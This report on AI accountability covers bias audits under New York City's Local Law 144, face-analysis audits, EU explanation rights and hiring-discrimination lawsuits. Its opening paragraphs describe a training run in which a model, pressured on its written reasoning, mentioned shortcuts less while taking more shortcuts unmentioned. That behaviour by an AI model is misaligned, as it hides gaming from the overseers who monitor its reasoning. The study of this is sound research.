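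Training that acts on a model's written reasoning can also make that reasoning less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, not part of any released model, that put direct pressure on the written reasoning. Wording related to shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent during the run, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Similarly, a company that penalised any mention of race in a hiring model's reasoning could make the reasoning look fair while the decisions stayed biased.

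Written reasoning may become less useful to inspectors even without such a penalty. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that better base models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, and that some kinds of training give models more control over what they write. The researchers expect both trends to make more intelligent models harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

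## What disclosure laws, public naming and lawsuits have achieved

Experiments can show what people might learn from an open model, but most companies open their models only when a law, a court or bad publicity forces them to. Even then, a company may disclose something and go on treating people as before. Researchers know much more about disclosure than about harm, because they can count the audit reports on employers' websites but can't easily tell whether any applicant got a fairer decision as a result.

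### Naming companies in public

The best evidence that publicly naming companies changes their products comes from face analysis. *Gender Shades* reported high error rates for darker-skinned women in systems from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) retested those companies' systems on the same photographs. It also tested systems from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered.

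| | IBM, Microsoft and Megvii (named) | Amazon (not named) | Kairos (not named) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in overall error | Down 5.7 to 8.3 points | No earlier test | No earlier test |
| Change in error for darker-skinned women | Down 17.7 to 30.4 points | No earlier test | No earlier test |
| Overall error, August 2018 | Lower than Amazon's and Kairos's | 8.66% | 6.60% |
| Error for darker-skinned women, August 2018 | Much reduced | 31.37% | 22.50% |

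All three named companies released new versions of their systems within seven months of the first audit, and accuracy improved most for darker-skinned women. Amazon and Kairos, which the audit had not named, could have read it too, but their systems still made many errors on darker-skinned women. This suggests that companies respond more to being named in an audit than to learning about a problem in their industry.

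The comparison is weaker than it looks, because nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos before. If Amazon's error rate for darker-skinned women had been 49 percent at the time of the first audit, Amazon would have improved about as much as the named company that improved least. There were also only five companies, and the ones named were not chosen at random. IBM and Microsoft may have had more staff to work on the problem, or already have been preparing new versions.

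The named companies also knew what kind of test they had failed, so their products could have improved more on those photographs than on others. Buolamwini co-wrote both studies, although other researchers could repeat the measurements. The results are good evidence that the products changed after the audit, but they do not show how many people the old versions had harmed or whether customers switched to the new ones.

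### New York City's audit law

Public naming depends on a researcher choosing to test a product. New York City's Local Law 144 instead makes employers arrange the tests and publish the results. The law, which took effect in July 2023, was the first in the world to require bias audits of commercial decision models.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, an employer may use a covered tool only if the tool has had a bias audit within the past year. The employer must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates. The auditor must be independent, but the employer chooses and pays the auditor.

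The audit reports an *impact ratio* for each sex, each racial group and each combination of the two. This is the same ratio of selection rates that the four-fifths rule uses.

Local Law 144 does not require the impact ratio to reach any particular level. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, though it might then break other discrimination laws. The law relies instead on applicants avoiding biased employers, and on employers choosing fairer tools to escape embarrassment or a lawsuit. By contrast, the court settlement over Meta's housing ads set a numerical target for the ads' audiences.

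In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues tested whether applicants could find the information. In late 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for a job, spending up to 30 minutes on each.

| | Employers | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had job openings in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Had no openings there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
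| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both an audit and a notice. The students searching for these documents often gave up after clicking through 17 or more pages, and they struggled to tell the audits from privacy notices and diversity reports. They also could not find notices that employers send only after someone applies. Most of the employers came from a list of companies that hire Cornell University graduates, so the figures may differ for other kinds of work.

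A longer search found more audits but not many more employers posting them. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published up to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, posted by 31 organisations. About 2 percent of the 500 largest American companies had a published audit.

### Employers decide whether the law applies

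Employers may have been following the law despite these low numbers, because the law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, a tool does this when the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

Suppose two employers use the same tool to choose whom to interview. One gives the tool's score 40 percent of the weight, and experience and education 30 percent each. The other gives the score 30 percent, and experience and education 35 percent each. The law covers only the first employer, even though an applicant could lose an interview because of the score at either one. Outsiders cannot see the weights and have no formal way to challenge what an employer says they are.

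Wright and colleagues use the term *null compliance* for cases where researchers can't find an employer's audit and so can't tell whether it is breaking the law. The employer may not use such a tool, may have decided that the law does not cover its tool, or may have posted the audit somewhere hard to find. Researchers can therefore count the employers they see complying, but not how many of the rest are breaking the law. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

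One employer said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City because of the law, though it still used them elsewhere. This is one of the few clear signs that the law changed how anyone hires. It does not show that applicants benefited, because human recruiters may also be biased and no law requires employers to audit them.

Employers also have a financial reason not to publish a bad result. The penalty is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. Losing a discrimination case can cost far more, and a published ratio below 0.8 would give a claimant useful evidence. In interviews for a related study, several auditors said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Another employer removed a report showing ratios below 0.8 for two groups. It did not explain why, and it may have stopped using the tool.

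The published audits therefore probably show better results than the unpublished ones. Only 9 of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, the four-fifths rule's threshold, but auditors in the same interviews said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail the rule.

### What the published audits leave out

Gerchick and colleagues found that even among the published audits, 53 percent had at least one ratio below 0.8. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, not by sex alone.

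The two studies conflict less than these figures suggest, because one counts ratios and the other counts audits. The 13 distinct reports in the earlier study contained about 30 ratios each. If 2.3 percent of ratios are low and the low ones are scattered at random, about half of all reports that size will contain at least one. This explains only part of the difference, because a report often covers several audits, each with fewer ratios than the whole report.

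Missing data could hide much larger disparities. In 83 percent of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants and left them out of the calculation. Suppose a tool has assessed n applicants known to belong to a group and selected s of them, and there are x applicants whose group is unknown. If all the unknown applicants belonged to this group, its true selection rate would lie between

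s / (n + x) and (s + x) / (n + x).

For example, suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, so the published ratio is 0.9. Another 40 applicants did not state their sex. If all 40 were women and the tool rejected them, it selected 45 of 140 women, and the true ratio is 0.64. If it selected all 40, the true ratio is 1.21.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated such limits wherever an audit gave the number of unknown applicants. The lowest possible value was below 0.8 for 70 percent of the ratios. That value assumes all the unknown applicants belong to one group, which is unlikely. When the researchers assumed the same mix as among the known applicants, the share fell to 28 percent. Both figures show how often a published ratio that looks safe can't rule out discrimination, but neither shows that the tools discriminated.

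An audit may also contain little or no data from the employer that posts it. The law lets auditors pool records from several employers that use the same tool, although each employer may set its own threshold. When there are too few real records, auditors may use invented test data. One audit gave imaginary applicants randomly generated scores, which will show little bias regardless of how the tool treats real people.

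The measure for tools that score applicants also fits poorly with how employers use them. The audit compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose a tool scores 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and half of each group is above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the 200 highest scorers, and they are 150 men and 50 women, women get interviews at one-third of the men's rate, which the published audit would not show.

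The law leaves auditors to decide much of how they conduct an audit. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), Cen and Alur point out that the rules do not settle how an auditor gets access to a model, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it. Most employers rent their tools from vendors, so neither the employer nor its auditor can usually examine the model or its training data. In those cases, the audit tests only outcomes and does little to explain a low ratio.

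It is also hard to tell whether the tools are getting fairer. Gerchick and colleagues found both a 2023 report and a 2024 report in only 13 cases, although the law requires an audit every year. Some employers had replaced the old report with the new one at the same web address. It was often unclear from the reports whether the tool had changed, so a better ratio could come from a fairer tool or a different set of applicants. Wright and colleagues concluded that nobody could know whether the law was reducing discrimination, increasing it or making it harder to monitor.

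### Waiting for complaints

Enforcement of Local Law 144 depends mainly on complaints, but applicants learn about a tool chiefly from the notice the employer must give them. If the employer leaves out the notice, applicants will seldom know they have anything to complain about.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". When the comptroller's staff phoned the city's 311 hotline with questions about hiring tools, 75 percent of the calls never reached the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) reports that DCWP had received very few complaints and had not checked whether its system was capturing them.

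DCWP had also reviewed the published material of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same material. Some of these may be lawful, but the difference suggests that DCWP did not know what to look for. In testimony, DCWP had acknowledged that it was not an expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination. It could have asked the city's technology office for help in deciding on possible violations, but the comptroller found that it did not.

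Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law when they published in 2025. DCWP has since agreed to carry out most of the comptroller's recommendations, including demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. It also has a new commissioner, more staff and a division for complex, data-driven investigations, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before the agency contacts them, which suggests that lawyers expect stricter enforcement but doesn't yet show that hiring has become fairer.

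The city may eventually produce better evidence, because New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how these tools affect employees. To show whether audits reduce discrimination, the study would need hiring records from before and after an audit, or from similar audited and unaudited employers.

### Newer state laws and the federal retreat

Illinois has taken a more direct approach. Since January 2026, its civil rights law has prohibited employers from using AI in employment decisions in ways that have a discriminatory effect, and from using postal codes as a proxy for a protected trait. Regulators can therefore act against discriminatory effects as well as missing documents. Employers must also tell employees when they use AI for these decisions, but the state has postponed its detailed rules on how to do so.

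Connecticut does not require audits, but from October 2027 employers must tell applicants and employees what a tool is for, which personal data it analyses and where the data came from. Earlier versions of the bill would also have made employers state the main reasons for an unfavourable decision, but legislators dropped that requirement. An applicant will therefore learn that a tool analysed her work history, but may not learn that she was rejected because of a gap in it. Courts may consider an employer's own bias tests when someone sues, which gives employers some reason to run them.

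The federal government, by contrast, is moving away from the four-fifths rule. The Justice Department rejected the rule in June 2026, and the EEOC plans to withdraw the guidelines that contain it. Individuals can still sue for disparate impact under Title VII. But Local Law 144 relied partly on employers' fear that a bad audit would attract the EEOC's attention. With less to fear, employers may be more willing to publish low ratios, but they have less reason to improve them.

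### The right to an explanation in Europe

Unlike Local Law 144, European law gives individuals the right to learn how an automated decision about them was made. An Austrian case shows how long it can take to use this right. A mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her credit as too poor.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) describes one woman's attempt to find out how the company had used her data. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". Austria's data protection authority ordered it to explain more. The company appealed, citing a trade secret, and lost in October 2019. The decision was final, but the company still gave her no further information. The Vienna city authorities, who were responsible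 for enforcing the decision, then ruled that the company had already told her enough.

She went to court again. An expert appointed by the Vienna court listed the least that the company should disclose:

- the personal data it had used, such as her date of birth and address
- the formula that produced her score
- the value it had given her for each factor
- the ranges within which different people receive the same value

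The expert also wanted the company to list the other scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The list would let her check whether the company had used the formula it described, a concern Kroll and colleagues had about published rules.

The Vienna court asked the EU's highest court for guidance, which ruled in February 2025 that a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), it may be appropriate to say how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over an algorithm alone is not enough, because it is not a concise and intelligible explanation.

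Suppose a lender requires 60 points, and an applicant gets 30 for her payment history, 15 for her income and 10 for her district. She would learn from a useful explanation that she was five points short and that an address in a district worth 15 points would have got her the loan. She could then check whether the lender had her address right. She might also suspect that the district was a proxy for ethnic background, but she could not confirm this from her own case. She would need to know how the lender scored people from other districts and what their ethnic backgrounds were.

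The ruling also limits the trade-secret defence. A company that wants to withhold information must show it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's. National law may not exclude trade secrets from disclosure as a general rule, as Austria's did. This is close to Cofone and Strandburg's proposal, since a company can keep some details from the public but cannot decide alone which ones.

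The ruling clarifies the right, but it does not show that explanations lead to fairer decisions. It also did not settle the woman's case, which went back to the Vienna court more than five years after she had won a final order. Few people would pursue a case for that long over a €10 phone contract. By contrast, the European Commission could fine X for breaching its transparency duties without waiting for a user to sue.

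Article 86 of the EU's AI Act contains a separate right to an explanation. It covers decisions that significantly affect a person and are made using the output of a *high-risk* system, a category that includes tools for hiring and assessing credit. The older right mainly concerns fully automated decisions, so an employer can try to avoid it by having a recruiter approve each refusal. Article 86 would make this harder because it also applies when a person makes the final decision.

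It is less clear when people can use this right. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026. It moved the duties for high-risk systems in employment and credit from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that obligations the amendment does not specifically address keep their original dates. If Article 86 is one of these, it has applied since 2 August 2026. A company could still argue that the right has no effect until the rules for high-risk systems begin, so applicants may have to wait until December 2027 to rely on it with confidence.

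### Suing without seeing the system

A lawsuit can force a company to hand over documents and data, but the claimant usually needs some evidence first. The most important American test case is a proposed class action that job seekers filed in 2023 against Workday, whose software screens applicants for many large employers. The plaintiffs allege that the software discriminates against Black applicants, women and people over 40.

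On 22 June 2026 Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, ruled that Workday must also face claims under California law, even from people who lived elsewhere and applied for jobs outside the state. She reasoned that the alleged misconduct took place at Workday's California headquarters, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). The case matters because it concerns the company that makes the software, while Local Law 144 puts its duties on employers, who often cannot examine the tools they rent.

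Lin also allowed a claim that the software screens out disabled people through proxies such as gaps in employment history. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the procedure for adding it.

Workday says the claims are false, its tools do not make hiring decisions, and they consider only qualifications, not protected traits. Such tools could still discriminate by proxy, since a gap in a CV can look like a weaker qualification but result from an illness. The judge has decided only that the claims may go ahead, and after three years no court has ruled on whether the software discriminates. The case therefore cannot yet show whether lawsuits make such tools fairer.

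Another lawsuit, against Eightfold AI, seeks access to job applicants' scores more directly. According to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, it will test whether these scores count as consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which lets people see and dispute reports that agencies compile about them. If the plaintiffs win, applicants might be able to correct mistakes in their scores without first proving discrimination.

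A suit by 26 Meta employees shows how hard it is to prove discrimination from outside a company. They claim that Meta used discriminatory AI tools to choose whom to lay off, and targeted them because they had disabilities or had taken medical or family leave. In July 2026 Judge William Orrick refused to stop Meta from completing their dismissals. He said the workers "were not in the rooms where it happened", as quoted in BNN Bloomberg's *Meta lawsuit highlights issues on discriminatory AI tools* (2026).

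His ruling did not decide whether Meta had discriminated, but it shows the limits of what dismissed employees can know. Suppose a company with 10,000 employees lays off 200 of the 1,000 who took leave and 900 of the 9,000 who did not. Those rates, 20 and 10 percent, would be a good reason to investigate. But a group of 26 dismissed employees would know only about their own cases and could not calculate either rate without the company's records. Even with both rates, they would have to find out whether a tool or a manager made the choices.

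Like most American workers, the Meta employees had also signed agreements to settle disputes through arbitration, so they cannot join a class action or put their case to a jury. Arbitration is confidential, and evidence that one worker obtains may never reach the others. Christine Webber, a civil rights lawyer, told Reuters that even a worker who proved that a system discriminated would have "no way of sharing that information with other employees".
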